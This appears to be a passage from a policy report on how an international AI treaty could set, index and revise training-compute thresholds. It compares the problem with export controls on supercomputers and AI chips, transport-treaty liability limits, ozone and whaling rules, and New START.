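The workload would double in the first year, as Moore expects the IAEA's would if the agency halved its plutonium value. After just over two years, the treaty body would need almost as many inspectors as the IAEA had in 1994. If the conference voted for each new threshold but not for more staff, its inspectors would soon be unable to check compliance with the limit.

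The increase would be smaller if inspectors checked sites instead of individual runs, since one data centre can host many runs. Under MIRI's drafts, clusters above 16 chips must already be in declared facilities, so a lower FLOP threshold alone would mostly add work at sites that inspectors already visit. Lowering the cluster limit would add much more work, because inspectors would have to find and monitor many more sites.

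Lowering only the ban threshold would remove the need for routine inspection of the newly banned runs, so the main cost would come from searching for secret ones.

Charging developers for inspections would work for large runs but not small ones. If an inspector costs $300,000 a year, two months of work cost $50,000. At the compute prices used earlier for New York's cost test, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million, so the fee would add less than 4%. A run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $14,000, so the fee would be more than three times the cost of the run. At low thresholds, the treaty body would need much cheaper checks, such as automatic records from the chips, or funding from states.

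If states paid for inspections, the largest contributors could block a revision even without a veto. For example, if the United States paid 40% of the budget and a majority voted to lower the threshold over its objections, it could refuse to fund the extra inspections. The new threshold would be legally binding, but inspectors would still apply the old one. Drafters could reduce this risk by making contributions rise automatically when the threshold falls, though the largest contributors might then be less willing to join.

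A treaty could also require its technical body to publish two numbers each year: its estimate, made without regard to cost, of how much compute is enough to train a dangerous model, and the lowest level at which its inspectors could reliably detect a run with their current budget. Pellaud's letter shows that the IAEA weighed physics and cost together in deciding to keep its values, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how far cost influenced the result. Moore argues that any gap between the agency's values and the amount needed for a weapon should be acknowledged and continually evaluated. If a treaty body estimated that 3 × 10^21 FLOP was enough for a dangerous model but could reliably detect only runs above 10^22, the parties would know the size of the gap and could decide whether to pay to close it.

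## Performance thresholds in computer export controls

Export controls on powerful computers are the closest precedent for a compute threshold, since they also attach a legal duty to an amount of computing power that goes out of date as hardware improves. Governments have had to revise these limits repeatedly because ordinary computers kept exceeding them, whereas the IAEA has kept the same significant quantities since 1977. The American limit rose from 195 million operations per second in 1992 to 190 billion in 2002, and the measure has changed since then.

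Export controls, however, differ from a training compute threshold in two important ways. They limit a computer's speed, whereas the threshold limits the total FLOP in a training run. They also become too strict as they age, so updating them late mainly results in lost sales, whereas an outdated threshold for a training ban is too lax.

### From 195 MTOPS to 190,000

Until 2006, US rules rated a computer by its composite theoretical performance, a figure that exporters calculated from the machine's design and expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A higher figure meant more raw speed but, as GAO's *Export Controls* noted in 1998, not necessarily better performance on a particular task.

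From January 1996 the limit depended on the destination. The rules sorted countries into four tiers, from close allies, which could buy any computer without a licence, to states such as Iran and North Korea, which could buy almost none. Most of the political argument concerned tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. The table shows the main limits above which an exporter needed a licence, as reported in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The limits from 1995 onwards are those for tier 3.

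| Decision | Military buyers | Civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit roughly doubled every year on average but still fell behind commercial hardware. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) lists two processors, AMD's Athlon (2,130 MTOPS) and Motorola's G4 (2,469 MTOPS), that were on sale that October and each exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers. A computer with eight of Intel's Pentium III Xeon chips reached 8,983 MTOPS, above the old civilian limit of 7,000. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta, Commerce Secretary William Daley* (1999), Daley showed reporters a PlayStation due in shops that winter and said the old rules would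 have controlled it.

Officials did not base the new limits on what a hostile state could do with a faster computer. According to the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (2000), the national security agencies had found no definite line between computers that are useful to a military and computers that are not. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, said at the 1999 briefing that engineers had designed the Stealth fighter on the equivalent of a 100 MTOPS machine, and that a slower computer just takes longer to do the same work.

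The administration instead set each limit at the lowest level it thought it could enforce. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that the president chose a limit of 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 because manufacturers expected to sell an eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS widely by early 2001. The limit of 190,000 MTOPS reportedly matched a popular server design with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips.

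This method depended on good forecasts. Hamre said that officials had looked at what every American company would be producing over the next six, twelve and eighteen months. A treaty body could ask chip makers for their production plans, but it couldn't get similar plans for gains in algorithmic efficiency, because researchers can't know in advance what they will discover.

The method also gave the regulated companies a lot of influence, since they supplied the forecasts. GAO's 1999 report found that the president had not defined key terms used to justify the new limits and had implied more foreign competition than the evidence supported. A treaty that set its compute threshold according to what developers planned to train next would give them the same kind of influence.

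### A six-month wait for Congress

In November 1997 Congress slowed some of these revisions. American computers had turned up at Russian and Chinese military research sites, and Congress responded with section 1211 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce or any of several other agencies objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence.

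The president could raise this notification level, but each new level took effect only 180 days after he justified it in a report to Congress. In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days for later reports. The table shows the first four increases.

| New notification level | Report to Congress | Took effect | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,500 MTOPS | 26 July 1999 | 23 January 2000 | Nearly 7 months |
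| 12,500 | 15 February 2000 | 14 August 2000 | About 6 months |
| 28,000 | 30 August 2000 | 26 February 2001 | 22 days |
| 85,000 | 19 January 2001 | 20 March 2001 | About a year |

The third row shows that the wait was poorly suited to the technology. The Federal Register (2000) announced that the 28,000 level would apply from 26 February 2001. By then the president had sent Congress a report raising the level to 85,000, and the new level took effect on 20 March, according to the Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002).

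The wait also left exporters with two inconsistent thresholds. The new civilian licence limit of 12,300 MTOPS took effect on 3 August 1999 (Federal Register, 1999), but the notification level stayed at 2,000 until the following January. A company selling a single-Athlon desktop computer to a Chinese business therefore needed no licence in principle, but still had to notify the government and wait to see whether an agency objected. Supporters of a shorter wait argued that some products could become obsolete in six months, according to HPCwire's *News Briefs* (2000).

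Few notifications led to a licence requirement. GAO reported in 1999 that the government had approved 4,092 high-performance computers for export to tier 3 countries since the law passed, and that 141 of them had required a licence.

Congress received little useful analysis despite the delay. The law (Counsel Stack, *50 U.S.C. § 4604*) requires each report to cover all significant military uses of computers at the new level and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO found that the August 2000 report mentioned only 22 of 172 known military uses below 28,000 MTOPS and didn't assess the effect of any of them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again called for a more thorough justification when the limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS. The new levels took effect anyway. A treaty that delays a new threshold so that states can review it should specify what happens if the technical body's evidence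 is incomplete. Otherwise, the parties may wait without getting a proper review.

Congress shortened the waiting period but did not abolish it. The Clinton administration had asked for 30 days, but the Senate voted 86 to 11 for 60, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Senate Relaxes Computer Export Regulations* (2000). In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law. The law was still in force in 2017, when President Trump delegated writing the reports to the secretary of commerce.

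The industry wanted to avoid these repeated decisions by tying the limit to the fastest or most widely available computers. Podesta, the White House chief of staff, also hoped for a system that relied less on ad hoc judgements. But the Defense Department refused automatic indexing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*. Hamre wanted people to judge the security consequences of each change and proposed a review every six months instead.

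His objection makes sense for a limit that rises, because an index would have relaxed the controls without anyone checking the result. In a training ban, an index would make the limit stricter. Governments with large AI industries would probably resist that, while security officials might welcome it.

### From MTOPS to adjusted peak performance

Frequent revisions could not stop buyers from linking many ordinary computers, none of which needed a licence, to get the performance of a restricted one. By May 1999 engineers had built such clusters from readily available parts, reaching about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that the president set more than a year later. GAO's 2000 report includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. It also quotes an analysis in which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters creates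 "a false sense of security".

Clusters were imperfect substitutes. Officials at the Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because users had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would have automated. But the expertise needed to build them was available worldwide.

MTOPS was also becoming a poor measure of single computers. It depended mostly on the processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory. Experts who met in December 1997 found that real systems' performance differed from the calculated figure by up to a factor of two, and they expected the gap to grow. GAO concluded three years later that the measure was outdated and invalid.

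The Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also wanted to abandon MTOPS, but it had no obvious replacement. GAO described several candidates and found that none would solve the cluster problem. The think tank argued that no single parameter could adequately measure a system's performance. Supporters of MTOPS replied that an imperfect measure that everyone understood was better than none.

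Governments eventually chose adjusted peak performance. It counts additions and multiplications of 64-bit numbers, and gives each processor a weight:

APP = the sum, over all processors, of speed × weight

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other processor. A computer with 100 processors that each perform 10^10 operations per second performs one trillion per second in total, so it scores 0.9 weighted teraflops if they are vector processors and 0.3 if they are not. The lower weight for ordinary processors presumably reflects how hard they are to control.

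The US adopted the new formula on 24 April 2006, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). GAO had called the old formula invalid more than five years earlier. McLoughlin and Fergusson pointed out that the change might also need congressional approval, because the 1997 law set its notification level in MTOPS. A treaty that named its unit of computation in the main text could have the same difficulty, which is a good reason to keep the unit in the annex with the threshold.

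A compute threshold avoids the cluster problem in principle, because it applies to the total operations of all the machines used in a run. The problem returns when inspectors use cluster size to decide where to look, as they would under MIRI's 16-chip limit.

### AI chips designed to fall below the limit

Adjusted peak performance was unsuitable for AI chips, which mostly process 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. The US has tried since 2018 to restrict China's access to advanced chips, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for chips that both scored at least 4,800 on a new measure of processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

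The department later named this measure total processing performance. It is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. It can also perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives the same score, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting the speed for shorter numbers. The A100 also met the condition on data transfer, so it needed a licence.

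About a month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence. Nvidia then adapted its newer H100 chip in a similar way and sold it as the H800.

In October 2023 the department removed the data-transfer condition, which brought both chips under control. It also introduced performance density, a chip's total processing performance divided by its area, so that companies could not get around the limit by selling several small chips in place of a large one. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a total processing performance of about 2,370, just below a threshold of 2,400. It had far less processing power than the H100 but could read data from memory faster, which is useful for running models. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 too, though it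 later began granting licences.

Nvidia needed about a month to respond to the first rule, and the department needed a year to respond to the A800. A treaty body would probably take longer, because states would have to agree on the new rule. AI developers could also adapt faster than Nvidia, which had to change a product. A developer could stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP or move some of its computation into a stage that the counting rules left out.

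### The Wassenaar Arrangement's consensus rule

American limits matter less if other countries sell the same computers. During the Cold War, the US and its allies coordinated their controls through a committee called CoCom, whose members could block one another's exports. CoCom ended in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. This voluntary group of states keeps common lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. Its 42 current members include Russia but not China.

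The lists have no legal force of their own. Each member writes them into its national law and decides for itself whether to license each export. A member must report when it refuses a licence for certain sensitive goods, but another member may still sell the same item to the same buyer. The members can change the lists only by consensus, so any one member can block a change.

For years, the members updated the limit on computers despite the consensus rule. They relaxed it in 1999, mainly in response to decisions the US had already made alone, according to a report to Congress on govinfo, the US government's document service. They raised it from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in December 2002, eleven months after the US had announced the same level for tier 3 countries. The US took another year to put the Wassenaar change into its own rules, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High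 Performance Computer Update* (2003). The members also approved adjusted peak performance in December 2005.

In these cases the largest exporter moved first and the group followed. Agreement was probably easier because most of the changes relaxed controls, so members gained sales by accepting them.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made agreement on new controls much harder. Most other members were now restricting exports to Russia, which could block any new item they proposed for the lists. Western governments have complained that it does so.

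Some countries responded by adopting matching controls under national law. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chip-making equipment in 2023 after talks with the US. Countries including Spain, France, Britain and Canada introduced controls on quantum computers in 2023 and 2024. These controls had a performance threshold that started at 34 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) and also depended on the error rate. In September 2024 the US adopted similar controls, with an exception that lets companies export these items without a licence to countries with equivalent rules. The EU added many of the same items to its common list in 2025.

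The freeze at Wassenaar was partial. The group kept meeting and published revised lists after 2022, though the changes seem to have been mostly minor. Its discussions are confidential, so outsiders can't count the proposals that Russia blocked or tell which ones would have failed for other reasons. The quantum controls are probably the best evidence of a blockage, because several governments agreed closely enough to adopt the same numbers but did so through national law instead of the common list.

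### Matching national limits on AI training

If one party blocked a change to a compute threshold, willing states could use the same workaround and each adopt an identical lower limit in domestic law. Under a binding treaty, this would work only for stricter limits, because a state that permitted more training than the treaty allowed would breach it.

States could adopt matching national limits quickly and keep the number current among themselves. But the arrangement would be fragile, since each government could change its own limit without asking the others. In 1993 the US raised its supercomputer limit to 2,000 MTOPS under an agreement with Japan, but Japan protested and raised its own only to 1,500. The US also withdrew its 2025 rule on exports of chips and model weights within months of issuing it.

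States that don't take part are the larger problem. Export controls can work without them if the participating states make the product, because outsiders then can't easily buy it elsewhere. A training limit, however, restricts a state's own developers. Suppose a treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP, one party blocks every cut, and the others divide their national limits by three each year to match a g of 3. After three years, their limit is 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and developers in the blocking state can legally use 27 times as much compute. Some companies would move there, and others would press their governments to raise the limit again.

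This would be tolerable for a reporting threshold, because the willing states would still learn about large training runs on their own territory. Their developers would also have little reason to move abroad to avoid paperwork.

Under a ban, having some states outside the treaty would be tolerable only if those states could not get enough chips to train a dangerous model. That is more realistic when the threshold is high. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 100,000 H100 chips about 12 days, and a shipment that large would be hard to hide. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes the same time on 1,000 chips, which a determined buyer could probably smuggle in. Because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls each year, the threshold would have to fall with it, and export controls would protect the ban less well over time.

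The workaround would fail if the blocking state already had large data centres or could make its own advanced chips. If the US or China kept the old limit, a lower limit elsewhere would not stop the most capable developers from training a dangerous model.

Access to chips could be a reason for smaller states to join. The American exception of 2024 makes trade in the controlled items easier for countries that adopt matching controls. States with a lower training limit could likewise sell AI chips freely to one another and require a licence for exports to everyone else.

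## Liability limits in transport treaties: indexing to a published figure

Governments have accepted an automatic formula for airline liability limits, although the US Defense Department refused to let computer export limits follow the market automatically. The formula is in the 1999 Montreal Convention, called the air carriage convention here to distinguish it from the unrelated Montreal Protocol on ozone. The convention limits what airlines owe for death, injury, delay and lost baggage, and ties those limits to consumer prices. The limits have risen three times since the convention entered into force in 2003, each time without a vote or a new ratification.

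The drafters had seen the older Warsaw Convention operate without such a formula. Raising a limit under it required a diplomatic amendment, which took a long time because states disagreed about how much a human life was worth, according to IISTL's *The new liability limits of the Montreal Convention 1999 take effect* (2019). Meanwhile, inflation eroded the limits. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) had studied the problem across transport treaties. Its *Report of the Working Group on International Negotiable Instruments* (1982) records that courts in some countries looked for ways around outdated limits, and that insurers charged more because they could no longer predict the awards.

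### How Article 24 works

The main limit applies to death and injury. An airline can't exclude or limit its liability for damages up to that limit. Above it, the airline can avoid paying by proving that it was not negligent. The convention states the limit in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), a unit that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) values from a basket of five currencies.

Article 24 of the Montreal Convention, reproduced in the UK Government's *Carriage by Air Acts (Implementation of the Montreal Convention 1999) Order 2002* (2002), requires the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that acts as depositary, to review the limits every five years. ICAO calculates the average rise in consumer prices since the last revision across the economies whose currencies make up the SDR, weighted by each currency's share. If this inflation factor exceeds 10%, ICAO notifies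 the parties of new limits, which take effect six months later unless a majority of the parties register disapproval within the first three months. A third of the parties can also request an early revision if inflation has passed 30%.

IATA's *Montreal Convention* (2024), a memo from the airlines' trade association, reproduces the short table containing ICAO's calculation for 2024. In 2023 consumer prices rose 4.1% in the United States (weighted 43%), 5.4% in the euro area (29%), 3.3% in Japan (8%), 7.3% in Britain (7%) and 0.2% in China (12%). The weighted average was about 4.1%, which raised ICAO's index from 113.2 to 117.9. The index started at 100 in 2018, so the inflation factor was 17.9%. The passenger limit was then 128,821 SDRs, and 128,821 × 1.179 = 151,880 SDRs, or about $200,000.

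The table gives the passenger limit after each review, from ICAO's *2019 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention of 1999* (2019) and *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024). The law firm AHBL explains that inflation was below the trigger in 2014.

| Review | Inflation factor | Passenger limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | – | 100,000 SDRs |
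| 2009 | 13.1% | 113,100 SDRs |
| 2014 | Below 10% | 113,100 SDRs |
| 2019 | 13.9% | 128,821 SDRs |
| 2024 | 17.9% | 151,880 SDRs |

The next revision included inflation from before 2014, because Article 24 measures inflation from the last revision rather than the last review. However, the first inflation factor covered only the period from 2003, when the convention entered into force, so the limits were never adjusted for inflation between 1999 and 2003. A model clause in UNCITRAL's *Unit of Account Provision and Provisions for the Adjustment of the Limit* (1982) avoids this gap by measuring from the year a treaty opens for signature.

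The starting date would matter much more for a compute threshold. If g is 3, the threshold becomes nine times too high during two years of ratification. Indexing from signature would correct this when the treaty entered into force, while indexing from entry into force would carry the error into every later threshold.

### Disapproval by a majority

Article 24 uses a form of tacit acceptance: a change takes effect unless a majority of parties objects. The convention had 140 parties in 2024, according to ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024), so about 70 states would have had to object. ICAO's *Revision of limits of liability under the Montreal Convention of 1999* (2024) reported that no majority had objected.

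The European Commission saw no reason to object, because the review was technical and followed a clearly defined calculation method. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)403* (2024), which reproduces the Commission's proposal, also notes that an objection from the EU might not have counted. The EU is a party in its own right, but the convention excludes regional organisations from the count for a majority. The Commission therefore addressed its proposed decision to the member states as well. An AI treaty open to the EU should specify how many objections the EU can register.

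The new limits still had to take effect in domestic law. Britain had prepared for this in 2002 by allowing the government to certify revised limits through an Order in Council, a form of executive order, so that each revision wouldn't need its own act of Parliament. A compute treaty would need a similar advance provision in the United States, given the appeals court's ruling on methyl bromide.

This record is only a weak test of majority disapproval. An inflation adjustment keeps an airline's liability roughly constant in real terms, so governments had little reason to organise against it. Each reduction in a compute threshold would impose a new restriction, so the states that host the largest developers would probably demand a stronger right to object as a condition of joining.

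### Yearly and overall caps at sea

A maritime treaty gives objectors more power and also restricts how far its liability limits can move. The International Maritime Organization's (IMO's) *Protocol of 1996 to amend the Convention on Limitation of Liability* (1996) limits what shipowners owe after an accident, according to the size of the ship. For example, the owner of a 30,000-ton ship originally owed at most 12.2 million SDRs for property damage.

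The protocol has no automatic formula. At least half of the parties must request a change, and IMO's Legal Committee can then adopt it by a two-thirds majority of the parties voting. The change fails if a quarter of the parties object within 18 months. Otherwise, it takes effect 18 months after that period ends and binds every party that has not withdrawn.

No limit may exceed the lower of two caps: the 1996 figure plus 6% a year, compounded, and three times the 1996 figure. Because the yearly cap counts from 1996, states can make later any increases they did not make earlier. At 6% a year, a limit triples in about 19 years, so since 2015 only the threefold cap has constrained new increases.

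The caps make tacit acceptance safer to ratify. In 1996, a parliament could work out the highest limit that other states could ever impose on its shipowners without its consent, and so could insurers. In UNCITRAL's earlier discussions, some delegates wanted automatic changes only up to a certain amount, with a conference to decide on anything larger. Others replied that a large increase is the correct result when inflation is unusually high.

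States used the procedure in 2012, after twenty of them proposed an increase. IMO's *Report of the Legal Committee on the work of its ninety-ninth session* (2012) records that Australia wanted an increase of 147%, the most the yearly cap allowed, while Japan wanted at most 45%. Supporters of a small increase pointed out that pollution claims for ships' fuel had exceeded the limits in only ten incidents since 2000. Supporters of a large one cited two Norwegian accidents in which costs exceeded the limits by $23 million and $36 million. They also wanted the new limits to allow for future inflation, because the next revision could not take effect until about 2023.

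The committee settled on a 51% increase, according to IMO's *Legal Committee (LEG)* (2012). The increase entered into force on 8 June 2015, according to the Hong Kong Marine Department's *Amending Schedule 2 of the Merchant Shipping (Limitation of Shipowners Liability) Ordinance*. That was four and a half years after IMO circulated the proposal. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year (g = 3), it would fall about 140-fold in that time.

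The dispute shows that states can disagree even about inflation. The protocol requires the committee to consider "changes in the monetary values" but does not name an index. Australia submitted a study by the accounting firm KPMG that put average inflation in the member states at 3.1% a year, which would have justified an increase of about 60%. The air carriage convention avoids this argument by naming the countries, the price indices and the weights.

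Maritime limits may also be easier to reject because setting them involves more discretion. A quarter of the parties can reject a negotiated maritime limit, but it takes a majority to reject an air limit that ICAO has calculated by formula. Requiring a majority to reject a new compute threshold would therefore be easier to justify if drafters could agree on a precise formula, while a quarter or a third would be more reasonable if experts had to use their judgement.

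### What an efficiency index would need

The analogy between these treaties and AI compute thresholds is weakest on measurement. Statistical offices measure consumer prices every month. ICAO only had to combine annual figures from a public IMF database, so any government could check the result. UNCITRAL's working group noted that governments constantly scrutinise consumer price indices and do not change the figures after publication. No comparable series exists for algorithmic efficiency, and published estimates of the yearly gain differ by a factor of ten or more.

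Errors in an inflation index affect a liability limit far less than errors in g affect a compute threshold. If statisticians had overstated inflation by one percentage point in each of the five years to 2023, the 2024 passenger limit would have been about 5% too high. Two estimates of g that differ tenfold would produce thresholds that differ by a factor of 100,000 after five years.

An efficiency index would first need a fixed definition. The annex could name a set of capability tests and record the scores that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP achieved when states negotiated the treaty. Each year, an index body would estimate the least compute needed to match those scores. If the estimate after one year was 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, the index would be 4 and the threshold would fall to a quarter of its original value.

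An average works better for tracking consumer prices than for setting a ban. Suppose the compute needed to match the original scores falls by a factor of 2 in writing, 4 in programming and 8 in biology. The geometric mean is 4, so an index based on it would put the threshold at 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer could then legally reach the original level in biology with half the threshold amount. If biology is the main danger, the index should follow the dangerous skill whose compute requirement falls fastest, even though this would restrict harmless work more than the average would.

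The index body would have to be independent of both the developers and the states that host them. ICAO has nothing to gain from a higher inflation factor, whereas an institute belonging to a government with a large AI industry would have an interest in a low estimate of g. The body would also need access to developers' training records and models, as would an assessment panel modeled on the ozone treaty's.

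A cap on each step would protect developers from a sudden cut based on bad data. If the cap were a factor of 4 a year and the index reading was 6, the threshold would fall by a factor of 4, and the remaining factor of 1.5 could carry over to the next year, much as unused room under the maritime protocol's cap does. Since the cap would delay cuts when progress was fastest, an index reading above it should trigger an urgent meeting, where the parties could approve the rest of the cut.

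The index would also need a floor, just as maritime liability limits have a threefold ceiling. With a floor of 10^22 FLOP, a ban threshold that started at 10^24 FLOP would reach the floor in about four years at g = 3 and about two and a half years at g = 6. Enforcement would be much harder below that level, so it is reasonable to require ratification for any further cut.

### Objections to an efficiency index

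Benchmarks soon become too easy for the best models, but this is less of a problem for an index that tracks a fixed level of capability, since its tests only need to show whether a model has reached that level. Leaked test questions are a bigger concern, because a small model trained on them can match earlier models' scores without having their abilities, and the index would then overstate progress. The index body could keep its questions secret and replace some each year. If it ran the old and new sets side by side for a year, it could link the two series, as statistical offices do when they change the basket of goods in a price index.

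Unlike shops reporting their prices, developers also have a reason to hide their best methods, because revealing a more efficient one would lower the limit on their own training. Inspections and penalties for false records would help, but could not uncover a method that a developer had never used in a declared run. The index body could also train models itself with published techniques. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million, so the body could afford a series of smaller runs every year. These would give a minimum estimate of progress that did not depend on developers' honesty, though it would probably be below actual progress.

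States would still dispute the data. A treaty could require the index body to publish its method in advance, and could let a successful challenge change the next year's figure without suspending the current one. But if the index body could only narrow g to between 2 and 20, no procedure would make its central estimate reliable enough to enforce automatically. In that case, the index could instead trigger a decision by the parties. UNCITRAL's working group considered a rule for liability limits under which the parties would have to review the limit once an index had moved far enough, but would choose the new number themselves.

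It is probably more practical to schedule cuts in advance, as suggested for a treaty with an adjustment procedure, and correct the yearly factor at each review. Suppose the timetable divides a threshold of 10^24 FLOP by 3 every year, and the first review takes place after two years, when the threshold is 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. If the index body then finds that efficiency has grown by a factor of 4 a year, the correct threshold is 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so the parties receive notice of a further cut by a factor of 1.8. The correction takes effect unless enough of them object, and the yearly factor becomes 4 until the next review.

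## What applies when the parties cannot agree

Even a timetable of cuts needs a default rule for reviews that end without agreement. It sets the threshold that applies in the meantime, and it often decides the outcome too, because a state that is content with the default has no reason to compromise.

### How the fallback shapes the bargain

The standard model of this problem comes from votes on local budgets. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) imagine an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget. The official proposes a figure, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level fixed by law, which might be last year's budget or zero. Voters accept any proposal that is at least as good for them as the fallback, so a worse fallback lets the official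 ask for more. For example, parents whose school would otherwise close will approve a bigger budget than they want.

A change in Oregon's school budget rules later provided a test. A district's fallback budget had depended on what it spent in 1916 and was often zero, but from 1987 to 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending. *The twilight of the setter*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, found that this change sharply limited the use of a bad fallback to win approval for large budgets.

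To apply the model to a treaty, suppose a strict state wants a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a middle state wants 10^24, and a lenient state wants 10^25. Each state judges a threshold by how many powers of ten separate it from its own preference, and accepts any proposal that is no worse than the default. The old threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The treaty either keeps that number as the default or cuts it automatically by a factor of ten each year. The table gives the result of a single vote in which only one state can make a proposal.

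| Default | All three must agree | Two are enough; the strict state proposes | Two are enough; the lenient state proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (old number) | 10^25 | 10^23 | 10^25 |
| 10^24 (one automatic cut) | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 10^23 (two automatic cuts) | 10^23 | 10^23 | 10^25 |

When all three states must agree, the default always applies, because one state already has the number it wants. The automatic cuts transfer the power to refuse from the lenient state to the middle state and then to the strict one, without producing a compromise.

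When two votes are enough, the middle state decides, and what it will accept depends on the default. A default of 10^25 is one power of ten above the 10^24 it prefers, so it will accept 10^23, which is equally far from 10^24, and the strict state gets everything it wants. After two automatic cuts, the lenient state can use the same tactic to bring the threshold back up to 10^25. Neither state can exploit a default of 10^24, because the middle state already has what it prefers. If every state could make proposals, the middle state could protect itself by proposing 10^24, which would win a majority against either extreme.

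The right to propose therefore matters as well as the default. In MIRI's September draft, the secretariat proposes each new threshold and the council can only accept or reject it, much as in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Real negotiations would be more complicated, because they can include repeated votes and deals across several issues, which the model leaves out. For example, a state might accept a lower threshold in return for access to chips.

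### The old number stays

Under most annexes, the old number applies until the parties adopt a new one. The IAEA's significant quantities have lasted this way since 1977, and the EU's threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in July 2026.

The International Whaling Commission, which has 89 member states, shows how long a minority can rely on this default. Its binding rules are in a Schedule to its 1946 convention, and changing them takes three quarters of the votes. Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay first proposed a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic in the late 1990s. In 2018 the vote was 39 to 25 in favor, short of three quarters, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018). The proposal failed again in October 2026, by four votes. Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* quotes Greenpeace as saying that two of the proposal's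 supporters, Finland and Luxembourg, did not attend.

If a ban threshold needs to fall, this default favours states with large AI industries, because their developers can legally train more capable models each year that the talks fail. If a reporting threshold needs to rise to keep up with the frontier, the default favours states that want more developers to report. A state with no large developers loses little by refusing an increase, since companies elsewhere do the reporting.

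### A scheduled step applies unless a vote cancels it

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) reversed the usual default for one of its cuts, which would take effect if the parties could not agree. Article 2(4) required each party to limit its CFC consumption to half the 1986 level from July 1998 "unless the Parties decide otherwise". Cancelling the cut required the agreement of two thirds of the parties voting, and those parties had to represent at least two thirds of total consumption.

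The negotiators made the cut harder to cancel than in an earlier UNEP draft, which would have let parties with only half of consumption cancel it. Half of consumption was still enough for an adjustment that tightened the limits. A country with 55% of consumption could therefore block any new cut alone, because the supporters would represent only 45%. To cancel the scheduled cut, it would need a two-thirds majority of the parties, including countries with roughly another 12% of consumption.

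The clause was never tested. In 1990, eight years before the cut was due, the parties replaced the cut with a full phase-out. The precedent shows that governments were willing to accept a cut they might be unable to stop, but not whether that cut would have survived if substitutes had remained expensive.

A scheduled cut to a compute threshold would favour states that want a strict limit, because the cut would take effect unless they agreed to cancel it. Scheduled increases would likewise favour states that want a looser limit. Scheduled increases seem acceptable for a reporting threshold that is meant to follow the frontier. For a ban, each increase would permit larger training runs without anyone checking that they were safe. The US Defense Department made the same objection to indexing computer export limits.

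### The limit lapses

New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Russia had offered to observe the main limits for another year, without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump said the idea sounded good, but his government never formally replied.

The limits did not disappear at once. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Russian foreign minister told parliament six days later that Russia would respect them as long as the United States did. American officials wanted a new treaty that also covered Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal, and one suggested that the United States could draw on weapons it had not deployed.

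A compute limit would be harder to preserve through informal promises of this kind. Satellites can still photograph missile silos after a treaty expires, but their images can't show how much of a data centre's computing went into one training run. Each government would have to trust the others or assume that they were already training larger models.

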